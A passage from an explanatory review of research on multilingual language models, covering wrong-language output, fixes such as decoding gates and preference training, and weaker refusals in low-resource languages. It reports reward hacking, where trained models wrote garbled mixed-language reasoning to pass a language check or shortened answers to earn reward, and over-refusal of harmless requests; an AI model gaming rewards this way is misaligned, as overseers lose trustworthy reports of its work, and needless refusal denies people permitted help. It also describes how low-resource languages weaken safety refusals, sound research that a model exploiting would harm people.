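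Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, found the same conflict in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. They fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on 500,000 English examples of reasoning and 10,000 in each of the five languages, then compared several kinds of reward training. The table shows their results on a set of competition maths problems, in percent, averaged over the five languages. The language columns give the share of reasoning steps in the required language.

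| Training | 4B: language | 4B: accuracy | 8B: language | 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 82.9 | 20.6 | 88.9 | 25.0 |
| Reward for correct answers | 1.0 | 32.9 | 7.3 | 40.0 |
| Small bonus for the right language | 93.3 | 26.8 | 98.2 | 31.8 |
| M-Thinker | 86.4 | 35.2 | 93.6 | 38.8 |
| Gradual change of language | 97.5 | 33.0 | 97.6 | 38.3 |

Rewarding the 4-billion-parameter model only for correct answers reduced the share of its reasoning steps in the required language from 59–97%, depending on the language, to 0–3%. A bonus of 0.1 for responses in the right language prevented this drop but lowered accuracy by six to eight points.

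The gradual method reduced performance much less. It started from English reasoning with 30% of the lines translated into the other language. During reinforcement learning, correct answers earned a bonus if enough of their steps were in that language, and the required share rose from 10% to 95% as the model improved. A penalty for diverging from the starting model slowed the change of language, as the formula above would predict, so the team repeatedly replaced that reference model with a more recent version of the model being trained. The different starting data may account for some of the advantage over the other methods, but the result suggests that how much performance a model loses by reasoning in Thai or Korean depends on how training proceeds.

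M-Thinker shows how a language reward can fail. Its reward combines a language check on the whole response with a stronger model's score for how well the reasoning agrees with reasoning in English. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained their own copy, it often wrote poor reasoning with English and Chinese words scattered through it. The response contained enough of the required language to pass the language check, and the English and Chinese words helped it get a high score from the stronger model.

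M-Thinker, a rival to the gradual method, does much worse when the language requirement is stricter. Its responses were both correct and consistent in 38.2% of cases when at least 80% of a response's steps had to be in the right language, but in only 22.9% when the threshold was 95%. The gradual method's figure fell only from 37.9% to 34.3%. The comparison used the team's own reproduction of M-Thinker, so the original may do better.

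The simple bonus also checked only the whole response, and the team didn't find the same exploitation there, so a coarse detector seems to be a serious weakness mainly when another part of the reward favours English. Rewards and penalties on other features of written reasoning may carry the same risk.

### Can training bring the language back?

*Cross-lingual Collapse* describes the loss as "largely irreversible", but the evidence for this is thin. The researchers trained a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO on Korean problems, hoping to restore its Korean reasoning, but the share of Korean fell steeply. If English still led to more correct answers, more of the same training would probably strengthen the preference for English, so this is a poor test of whether the change is permanent.

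Supervised examples work much better. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned four models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Nvidia to reason in Greek. They counted a chain of thought as Greek if at least 90% of its letters were Greek. Before training, the Alibaba and OpenAI models produced no Greek chains of thought on 5,156 Greek questions. Most of their reasoning mixed Greek with English, and in the Alibaba model only 4.2% was purely English.

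The training data paired each Greek question and its Greek reasoning with the same question and reasoning in English. After training, the four models reasoned in Greek on 97.4–98.1% of the Greek questions and still used English for the English ones. Suitable training examples can therefore override even a strong tendency to reason in English.

The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 on the Greek questions fell from 80.6% to 73.7%. But retraining one version with a different random seed changed its score by up to 7.7 points, so the fall may be noise. About a quarter of the answers also lacked the required final line, which lowered the score regardless of how well the model reasoned.

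An earlier version of the training used only Greek reasoning. Qwen3.6 trained this way still reasoned in English when asked English questions, but when given a Greek question and told to reason in English, it never complied in 1,000 attempts. The model seems to have over-generalised from its Greek fine-tuning, learning to match the language of the question so strongly that it ignored explicit instructions. Training on the paired data raised compliance to 44.8% in Qwen3.6, while the two Nvidia models stayed at zero.

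Kirouane and Petrocheilos then tested whether reinforcement learning would undo the Greek reasoning. They rewarded Qwen3.6 for correct, complete and properly formatted answers, with no language reward and no penalty for diverging from the starting model. Training used 2,000 prompts, with eight attempts at each. The share of reasoning in Greek went from 98.0% to 98.2%. The share of answers without the required final line fell from 24.1% to 2.5%, so the training was strong enough to change other behaviour.

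This contrasts with the near-total loss that Wang, Liu and colleagues found after supervised training in five other languages. One difference is how much reasoning in English could improve accuracy. In a controlled comparison on an early version of the Greek model, the language of the reasoning changed accuracy by only 1.4 points, which is within the noise. The odds formula predicts almost no change for so small a gap. Training also had few English answers to reinforce, because with 98% of attempts in Greek, only about 15% of Greek problems would have at least one of their eight attempts in another language.

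In the five-language experiment, the accuracy gap between English and the other languages varied widely. After supervised training, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 65.9% of the problems on an easier maths test in English, 65.6% in French and 0.4% in Japanese. The share of reasoning steps in French still fell from 90.5% to 16.6%, although a reward for correct answers should have discouraged reasoning in Japanese but not in French. One model handled all five languages, so a preference for English that raised accuracy on Japanese problems could have spread to French ones.

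The Greek result comes from one model family and one random seed, and the training was short. Training the same model for longer on problems that it solves much better in English would show whether it keeps reasoning in Greek when English earns more reward.

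## Which fixes work, and what does each cost?

The easiest fix is to name the required language in the prompt. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* reports a test in which Llama 3 8B summarised news articles in eight languages, including Russian, Korean, Thai and French, with each prompt written in the article's language. When the prompt did not name the language, an average of 91% of responses were in the wrong one. Adding the equivalent of "in Russian" or "in Thai" cut the average to 6.5%, although the rate for Korean was still 27%.

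A general warning helps much less. Zhang and colleagues explained language confusion to Qwen3-8B, showed it a Korean sentence with a stray English word and a corrected version, and told it to avoid such errors. When the model then translated English into Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell only from 4.5% to 4.2%. A translation request already names the target language, so the warning probably added little information.

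Worked examples can help a lot or do harm, depending on the model. Marchisio and colleagues added sample questions and answers before the prompts of the Language Confusion Benchmark. The table shows line-level pass rates in percent.

| Model and prompt | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Command R Base, question-and-answer layout | 85.3 | 20.9 |
| Command R Base, one example | 94.1 | 90.7 |
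| Command R Base, five examples | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Command R, no example | 98.6 | 68.1 |
| Command R, one example | 68.3 | 82.9 |

The examples were never in the language the test prompt required, so Command R Base couldn't have picked the right language by copying them. They seem to have shown the model that it should answer a request instead of continuing or translating it.

Command R, the instruction-tuned version, did not need an example to learn the task. Adding one helped it follow requests such as "Reply in Turkish" but lowered its monolingual pass rate by 30 points. In the monolingual tests, the example was an earlier exchange in a different language from the user's question, and nothing else in the prompt indicated which language to use.

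### Temperature and search

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. The software divides each token's score *z* by the temperature *T* before converting the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(z / T) / Σ exp(z / T)

In an illustration by Marchisio and colleagues, "the quick brown" could be followed by "fox" or its Chinese equivalent, among other candidates. At a temperature of 1, with a nucleus of 75%, the Chinese word has a 16% chance. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 gives "fox" more than 75% of the probability, so it is the only token left in the nucleus.

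Lower temperatures also reduced stray words in real answers. For six languages in non-Latin scripts, Command R's word-level pass rate was 86.5% at a temperature of 1, 96.3% at 0.3 and 97.2% at 0, where the model always picks its most probable token. Japanese improved most, from 74.5% to 96.9%. The drawback is less varied text. Changing the temperature or the nucleus size did less to prevent lines in the wrong language, moving the cross-lingual line-level pass rate by only about four points.

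Setting the temperature to 0 helped Qwen3-8B little, because in most of its errors the wrong token was already the most probable one. In Zhang and colleagues' translation test, this setting reduced stray Chinese and Japanese characters no more than the warning did.

Widening Command R's beam search from one partial answer to ten raised its monolingual word-level pass rate from 97.8% to 99.0% but lowered its cross-lingual line-level pass rate from 74.1% to 68.4%. The cross-lingual rate fell by more, 8.3 points, in languages outside the Indo-European family, such as Korean and Turkish. Wider searches also increased wrong-language output in zero-shot translation.

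### A gate that blocks tokens

A token in the right language is usually among the leading candidates, so software can block tokens in the wrong language and let the model continue. The difficulty is deciding when a foreign word is wrong. Zhang and colleagues propose the Language Confusion Gate, a small network that makes this decision at every step. It takes the model's final internal vector as input and predicts which groups of tokens may come next: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, or everything else.

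The gate learns from the model's own predictions, so nobody has to label the data by hand:

1. Run the unchanged model on about 78,000 samples covering more than 200 languages.
2. At each position, divide every token's score by the length of its vector, which removes the advantage of tokens with long vectors.
3. Take the most probable tokens under the adjusted scores, and mark every group that appears among them as allowed.
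4. Train the gate to predict these marks from the internal vector.

When the model writes, the software blocks tokens from any group that the gate doesn't allow, except symbols and scripts in the "everything else" group. It blocks nothing if the model's leading candidates include no allowed token. It also always allows the script of the previous word, which lets the model finish a foreign name but means the gate can't end a run of English once the first English token has got through.

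The table shows the percentage of translations with stray characters, without and with the gate, for sentences whose human translations contain no Latin letters.

| Model | Latin letters | Chinese or Japanese characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 4.4 → 0.4 | 1.0 → 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.1 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4 → 2.9 | 3.0 → 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 → 0.5 | 0.2 → 0.1 |

Translation quality stayed the same or improved slightly. A gate trained without the length adjustment left Latin letters in 6.2% of Qwen3-8B's translations, three times the rate with the adjusted gate. The gate may slightly reduce performance on harder tasks. On programming problems posed in Arabic and Hebrew, Qwen3-8B's success rate within ten attempts fell from 86.7% to 84.4%.

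The gate also blocks some foreign words that belong in the text. It would have blocked 13.3% of the places where human annotators judged that Qwen3-8B had used English appropriately. On sentences where Latin letters may be appropriate, the gate reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's translations containing any from 46% to 26%. Human translators used them in 38%, so the gate seems to have overcorrected, although Claude Sonnet 4 used them in only 23%.

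The gate's training labels come from the model's own likely tokens, so it should be better at stopping stray words than at stopping a confident switch to English. If the model assigns high probability to an English answer to a Korean question, the labels will allow Latin script. The gate also can't tell English from Spanish, or Thai from Hebrew, because it only distinguishes groups of scripts.

### Boosting one language or subtracting another

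*Language-Aware Token Boosting* adds a fixed amount, 5 in the main tests, to the score of every token in the required script instead of blocking other scripts. This multiplies the odds of those tokens against all others by e⁵, or about 148. If English tokens have 90% of the probability and Thai tokens 10%, the boost raises the Thai share to 94%. The relative probabilities among the Thai tokens stay the same.

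An adaptive version adds 1,000, which in effect bans other scripts, but only when the choice of script is uncertain. This means that the most probable token in the required script and the most probable token outside it differ in probability by less than 0.8. An English word with a probability of 95% is therefore still allowed, while one with a probability of 60% is blocked.

On the news summaries, boosting reduced the average share of wrong-language responses to 1.4%, and the adaptive version reduced it to 1.5%. The share was 6.5% with the prompt that named the language and 2.8% with a multilingual copy of Llama 3 8B. Nearly all the remaining errors with boosting were in Korean. Boosting also produced slightly better summaries than the prompt alone.

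Too strong a boost forces legitimate foreign terms into the required script. In one Thai summary, the model spelled "UNODC" in Thai letters, while the adaptive version kept the Latin letters. But the adaptive version is slower, producing 838 tokens per second versus 1,146 for the unmodified model.

Boosting can also harm a model that doesn't need it. Qwen3-4B wrote no summaries in the wrong language without boosting. The paper reports no loss of quality for this model, but its table shows lower scores in seven of eight languages. In Hindi, ROUGE-L, which measures the longest word sequence shared with a human summary, fell from 21.8 to 16.6 with the plain boost and to 18.4 with the adaptive one. Keeping the relative probabilities of Hindi tokens doesn't protect names and abbreviations in other scripts, which may explain some of the loss.

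Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, use the model's own response to a wrong instruction. At each step, they run the model again with the tag for an unwanted language and subtract part of the result:

value = P(token, given the required language) − λ × P(token, given the unwanted language)

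Suppose a model asked for German gives "the" a probability of 0.5 and "der" 0.4, and when asked for English gives them 0.9 and 0.01. The method scores each word by multiplying its English probability by λ and subtracting the result from its German probability. With λ at 0.5, "the" scores 0.05 and "der" 0.395, so the German word scores higher. With λ at 0.1, "the" still scores slightly higher, at 0.41 to 0.399. A name that is equally likely in both languages also loses value, but it will usually still score highest if no other word is nearly as likely. The method therefore needs no list of permitted foreign words, and it can separate languages that share a script.

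The main test covered 57,684 translations in 57 directions, with λ at 0.1. Sennrich and colleagues combined the language contrast with a contrast against a random source sentence, which discourages invented content. On the translation model M2M-100, the random-sentence contrast alone raised English outputs from 260 to 375, and adding the language contrast reduced them to 88. Translation quality improved on average but fell slightly between English and German or French, mostly because of the random-sentence contrast.

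Language contrast also helped Llama 2 Chat, which often answered in English when asked to translate English into German, even after seeing an example. Subtracting the probabilities it gave when told to "translate" into English reduced the error, and generally reduced it further as the weight on those probabilities, λ, increased. Quality began to suffer only when λ exceeded 0.7. The main drawback is the extra computing time, because each contrast requires another run of the model at every step.

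### How little training is enough

Training can remove the need to intervene in every answer, and may not take much data. The training mixture that nearly eliminated wrong-language lines in Command R Base's monolingual answers was 10% multilingual. *LinguaMap* describes a much smaller dataset of 2,500 business exam questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, 2,000 of them for training. Each question came with reasoning in the same language.

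The researchers updated only the last few layers of Qwen3-32B, about 1.5 billion of its 32 billion parameters. They chose these layers because the required language overtook English only after layer 55, where the internal vectors for different languages also began to diverge. The table gives the percentage of answers in the required language, then the task score in percent.

| Test | Before | Last layers tuned | All layers tuned |
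|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in other subjects, English instructions | 8.4 / 60.5 | 99.6 / 74.4 | 99.9 / 78.8 |
| Maths problems, all in one language | 65.6 / 66.6 | 99.2 / 86.8 | 99.5 / 90.5 |
| Reading questions with misleading English text | 42.0 / 15.8 | 97.6 / 18.1 | 76.0 / 17.8 |

The 8.4% makes the original problem look worse than it was, because an English answer is a reasonable response to English instructions followed by a Spanish question. But even when the whole prompt was in Spanish, Qwen answered only 0.3% of the exam questions in Spanish, which is a clear failure. Tuning randomly chosen layers reduced task scores to below 2%, so the choice of layers matters.

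Some damage doesn't show up in the averages. Qwen's score on Hindi reading questions fell from 29.5 to 17.1, and tuning every layer had a similar effect. Because the training questions included no English, the multilingual model BLOOM also sometimes answered English questions in another language. After its last layer was tuned, BLOOM answered 87.5% of English exam questions in English, down from 99.0%. With a less suitable choice of layers and training time, the share fell to 34.6%. BLOOM still answered English maths and reading questions in English, and Qwen almost always did too, so the side effect depends on the task and the model.

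The unchanged middle layers that *LinguaMap* cites are weak evidence that the fix stayed local, because the researchers froze those layers, which must therefore produce the same vectors as before for the same text. Freezing them does mean that the middle layers still lean towards English, and the tuned layers override this.

### Training against mixed answers

Another approach gives the model wrong-language answers as examples of what to avoid. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, tested odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a penalty to ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

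loss = −log P(good) − β log σ(log [odds(good) / odds(bad)])

Here "good" is a Korean answer and "bad" is an English answer to the same Korean prompt. The odds are P / (1 − P), β is a weight, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty shrinks as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

They trained OLMo 2 7B on about 10,000 such pairs and compared several methods. The table shows the percentage of responses in which more than 90% of sentences were almost entirely Korean.

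| Training | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 0.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the Korean answers | 99.7 | 96.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 92.7 | 52.1 |
| ORPO | 99.7 | 96.8 |

Lee and colleagues argue that models mix languages because ordinary training never explicitly penalises it. Their results don't support this very well, because supervised fine-tuning on the Korean answers has no such penalty and worked just as well. ORPO did lower the probability the model assigned to mixed-language text, but this made no visible difference to the model's output.

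Neither supervised fine-tuning nor ORPO noticeably lowered scores on a Korean multiple-choice test, but scores did fall on broader tests. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with ORPO on multilingual data, its accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 61.4% to 57.3%.

A penalty on a whole answer also affects its correct parts. *TLPO* (for token-level policy optimisation) tries to avoid this by training only at the confusion point, which a detector finds in the model's answer. The method then takes the 16 most probable tokens at that position, generates three more tokens after each to check its language, and gives each candidate *i* a reward *R*. The direction and size of the adjustment depend on:

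Aᵢ = pᵢ (Rᵢ − μ) / Z

where *p* is the token's probability, *μ* is the average reward weighted by probability, and *Z* scales the absolute values to add up to 1. Suppose there are three candidates, a wrong-language token with a probability of 0.5 and two correct ones with 0.3 and 0.1. If correct tokens earn 1 and the wrong one 0, the values are −0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The more likely correct token gets three times the push of the other, which helps to preserve the model's original preference between them.

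The researchers trained four models separately for Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The table shows the average share of responses without a wrong-language word and the average accuracy on other tasks, in percent, under two rules for English words.

| Training | English allowed: pass rate | Accuracy | English an error: pass rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 58.2 |
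| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.1 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 50.7 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 98.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 97.3 | 55.1 | 69.8 | 54.6 |
| Token-level optimisation | 99.2 | 58.1 | 77.6 | 56.2 |

Token-level training had the best pass rate and the smallest loss of accuracy under both rules. The 47.2% for supervised fine-tuning is not a fair comparison. Its accuracy scores are identical under both rules, which suggests that the team tested the same models twice. The training answers may also have contained English words, since the team describes removing foreign characters only from the prompts.

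Training a model to avoid English lowered its accuracy by about two points, compared with 0.3 points when English was allowed. *TLPO* attributes this to the model's reliance on English for knowledge and reasoning. After the stricter training, 43% of responses to cross-lingual prompts still contained a wrong-language word. Training also took about 6 to 10 hours for each model and language on eight high-end graphics processors.

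The team also tried GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a clean response and −1 for one with a wrong-language word. Llama and Ministral soon wrote much shorter answers, and Gemma's shrank to about three-quarters of their original length. The models probably earned some of their reward by writing less.

### Changed defaults and blocked output

A fix changes a model's default if the model still uses the required language without a special prompt or decoding software. Otherwise, the old behaviour returns when someone removes the prompt or software. A new default may not last through further training, which these tests didn't examine. The table also includes fixes from earlier sections.

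| Fix | Does it change the default? | Was it tested beyond its own languages and prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the language in the prompt | No, it overrides the default for one request | Eight languages, but one task |
| Worked examples | No, they work only while in the prompt | Yes, with examples in other languages, which harmed one model |
| Lower temperature | No, it makes less likely tokens rarer | It needs no training data; results varied by model |
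| Learned gate | No, it blocks tokens | New tasks, but its training covered over 200 languages |
| Token boosting | No, it outweighs the default | Eight languages, but one task |
| Language-contrastive decoding | No, it subtracts the unwanted language | Yes, one setting across 57 directions |
| Switching off neurons | No, it blocks their effect | New prompts, with neurons chosen for each language |
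| Separate decoder tokens for each language | Yes, from the start of training | Yes, on untrained translation directions |
| Training against false instructions | Yes | Yes; it worked for French but mostly failed for Japanese |
| Adding 10% multilingual data | Yes | New prompts; no separate result for languages left out |
| Tuning the final layers | Yes, but only in those layers | New subjects and tasks; English sometimes suffered |
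| ORPO | Yes | New prompts, mainly in the trained languages |
| Token-level optimisation | Yes | New tasks, in the trained language |
| Rewarding the required language | Yes | New maths problems, in the trained languages |

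## Does safety training fail across languages in the same way?

Many chat models refuse harmful requests less often when the request is in a language with little text online. Developers teach refusal, like the choice of output language, mostly in English and need it to hold in every language people use. But pretraining trains a model far more on writing Korean than on declining requests, so it is less certain that the model ever learned to refuse in the languages where it fails to.

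### The multilingual refusal gap

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured the gap in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages, such as English, Polish and Japanese, each make up more than 1% of the archive. Seven medium-resource languages, such as Arabic and Hindi, each make up 0.1–1%, and six low-resource languages, such as Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba, each make up less than 0.1%. Each model received 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in every language, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was a refusal.

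The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. From high- to low-resource languages, Gemma 2's refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 70.3%, Llama 3.1's from 83.5% to 32.5% and Qwen 2.5's from 85.6% to 28.8%. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 92.5% of 600 sampled answers. The judge more often mislabeled a non-refusal as a refusal than the reverse, so the true refusal rates may be slightly lower.

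A model that handles a language badly might do everything badly in it, so Aziz and colleagues also measured how often models refused harmless requests. The rate averaged only 9.8% in low-resource languages, which suggests that most refusals still depended on whether the request was harmful. Qwen in Yoruba was an exception. It refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so whether a request was harmful had little effect on whether Qwen refused it.

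This check can't fully rule out a general failure, because a garbled answer to a harmless request also counts as a non-refusal. On a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen scored 26–28% in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, barely better than guessing. Gemma scored no better, at 23–29%, yet it refused 67–86% of harmful requests in the same languages. Poor general ability in a language evidently doesn't prevent a model from refusing in it.

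Not all newer models have the gap. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models on 200 harmful English requests and versions of them in 59 other languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer and the percentage of closely matched harmless requests that the model refused.

| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
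|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |

Olmo showed the familiar pattern of perfect safety in English and much worse results in other languages. Llama did worse in English than in other languages, although its English figure rests on only 26 harmful answers. Qwen was safe on average across all the languages and refused few harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b was about as safe but refused almost a third of them. The refusal figures for harmless requests probably overstate the problem, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the labels that marked requests as harmless.

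### Does the model recognise the harm?

The dispute over the cause began with evidence that models have one refusal mechanism for many languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the internal vectors that several models produced for harmful and harmless requests in 14 languages. The average difference between the two pointed in roughly the same direction in each language. When the researchers computed this difference from one language and strengthened or weakened it inside the models, refusals rose or fell in the other languages too.

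They also found that harmful and harmless requests lay closer together in many other languages than in English. They proposed that this poor separation weakens the refusal signal and leaves those languages less protected. On this view, the model has a working refusal mechanism but doesn't clearly distinguish the requests that should trigger it.

Aziz and colleagues disagree. They computed a harmfulness direction *v* from the ten high-resource languages and gave every request *x* a score:

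score(x) = h(x) · v

Here *h* is the model's internal vector at the end of the request. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had a more than 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, compared with 50% if the scores did not separate the two. This was true even in some languages in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests.

However, the scores were lower overall in low-resource languages, so fewer harmful requests reached the range in which the models normally refuse. Strengthening the signal restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed a larger increase. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models usually represent the harm but fail to act on it.

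Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, come to a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each language they subtracted the average vector for safe requests from the average for harmful ones, then measured how much of the English difference remained:

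retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

The share would be 100% if the two differences were identical. It was below 10% for nearly every combination of model and language, and often close to zero or negative. Swahili in Llama was the exception, at about 27%. Oppong and colleagues take this as evidence against a universal representation of harm.

Both results can be true, because one measures how reliably the scores differ and the other measures how large the difference is. Suppose that in English, harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 10, and that the model refuses anything above 5. In another language the averages are 0 and 1, and each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The retained share is 10%, but a harmful request still scores higher than a harmless one 92% of the time. A threshold chosen for that language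 would separate most harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model, using its English threshold of 5, would refuse almost none.

This doesn't reconcile all the figures. The retained share for Amharic in Llama is about −7%, which means harmful requests scored lower on average than safe ones. But Aziz and colleagues found separation far above chance in every low-resource language, including Amharic, in a Llama model of about the same size. They used different requests, read the vectors at layer 10 instead of layer 16, and computed their direction from ten languages instead of English alone. Any of these differences could explain the conflict.

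Aziz and colleagues provide stronger causal evidence because they changed the signal and saw refusals change, while Oppong and colleagues only observed the signal. The models also split Amharic words into many small fragments, which may distort the vectors independently of safety training.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Oppong and colleagues also think that models "encode the concepts without routing them to safety mechanisms". Their main evidence is that models produced very similar vectors for a literal translation of a request and a version adapted to local culture. This shows that a model treats the two wordings alike, but not that it encodes either as harmful. More relevant is a single example in which the Mistral model answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent Swahili.

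### A mixture of failures

One attempted fix suggests that the cause differs between models. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the models' internal vectors and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests per language. The software then strengthened the refusal signal for requests classified as harmful and removed it for those classified as harmless. Refusals of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%.

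Of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered, the classifier had wrongly labelled 94% as harmless. For Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% of the harmful requests it still answered, but the model answered them despite the stronger signal. Llama's failures were evenly split between the two types. A better threshold would fix most of Gemma's remaining errors but not most of Qwen's.

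How strongly a model represents refusal also varies by language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Strengthening the English refusal signal nearly eliminated harmful answers in Belarusian but only halved them in Bashkir and Tajik. Harmful and harmless requests were also harder to separate in those two languages, and refusal signals computed from either one had no reliable effect in any language. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, which may be why it behaved more like English.

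These results suggest the dispute is one of degree. If a model knows a language moderately well, it may represent harm clearly enough in that language for a small adjustment to restore refusals. In the languages it knows least, that representation may be too weak for the adjustment to work. Ivanova's study covers one model and three new languages, which is too few to establish how well a model must know a language before the adjustment works.

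Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for the connections between neurons that support refusal in English and nine other languages. Answers tended to be safer in languages that shared more of these connections with English. Disabling the shared connections increased harmful answers far more than disabling an equal number of random ones, so the shared connections contribute to refusal.

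A simpler explanation for the correlation with safety is that a model may both share more connections and behave more safely in languages it knows well. But the team also improved safety by training only the connections involved in refusal, less than 1% of the model's parameters. In one test covering five languages, Gemma 2's rate of harmful answers fell from 12.3% to 2.3%. It is easier to explain why such a small change worked if most of the mechanism was already there.

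### What English-only training can transfer

Training on English alone can reduce some harmful output in many languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used direct preference optimisation to train models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then gave the models the openings of toxic texts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each opening. The table shows the percentage of openings with at least one toxic continuation.

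| Model | Before | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The effect was weaker in the larger models, probably because the team updated fewer than 2% of the trainable parameters in those models, but all of them in the two smallest. The text also became somewhat less fluent.

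Li and colleagues traced the transfer to neurons that several languages share. These neurons responded to toxic openings and raised the probability of toxic words across languages, so English training that made them less active also reduced toxicity in other languages. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Transfer was stronger for languages in which the model's internal vectors could match sentences with their English translations.

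Toxicity reduction may transfer across languages more easily than refusal. A model continuing a text can become less toxic by making certain words less likely, but to refuse, it has to recognise what the user wants and give a different kind of answer. Li and colleagues also point out that earlier studies had found little transfer for refusal.

The Llama example, in which a push on the internal vectors turned a Spanish refusal into an English one, provides almost no evidence about harmful requests. Srivastav infers from it that safety training in English carries over to other languages, but the model had mistakenly refused a harmless sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes. The refusal also disappeared when Srivastav applied the push at a different layer.

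### RefusEU

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tests this more directly. It introduces RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a preferred refusal and a rejected harmful answer for preference tuning. The researchers started with copies of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other developers had removed, and trained them on different selections of languages. The table shows the percentage of test requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over all 12 languages.

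| Training data | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 67.9 |
| English only | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| All except English | 2.1 | 2.0 |

English-only training removed more than 90% of the harmful answers in both models. For the smaller model, it worked slightly better than training on all 12 languages, although the paper's text describes the 12-language mixture as best for both. For the larger model, the mixture was clearly better. After English-only training, the larger model still gave harmful answers to 9.1% of requests in the six lower-resource languages (19.8% in Slovenian), compared with 1.2% in the other six.

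Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough. Their results support this for the 70-billion-parameter model, but the 12-language mixture contained 12 times as many examples as the English set, so some of its advantage could come from the additional data.

Their single-language runs on the 8-billion-parameter model used the same number of examples for each language, which avoids this problem. The copy trained on English gave harmful answers to 2.5% of requests on average, the copy trained on French to 3.5% and the copy trained on Latvian to 20.8%. The Latvian copy gave harmful answers to 8% of Latvian requests but 35% of English ones. Safety training therefore does not transfer automatically, even into English, and it seems to transfer best from a language the model knows well. Related languages, such as Polish and Czech, tended to have similar results.

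The starting models may make transfer look easier than it normally is. Meta had safety-trained them before other developers removed the refusals, so a few thousand English examples may have restored an earlier behaviour instead of teaching a new one. Also, all the preferred answers were refusals, so part of the improvement could come from a greater tendency to refuse any request.

English-only training also reduced the share of answers that the smaller model gave in the language of the question, by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Safety therefore transferred to German better than answering in the language of the question did. The share of answers in the right language also fell for some languages after training on all 12 languages or on all except English. The larger model almost always answered in the right language, whatever its training data.

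Other models can also refuse harmful requests in the wrong language. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to no more than 2% of requests, but it almost always refused in English, with the same short sentence. An English reply to a Slovak request can be a successful refusal and still be in the wrong language, so a score for only safety or only language would miss part of the result.

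### Training with harmful and harmless pairs

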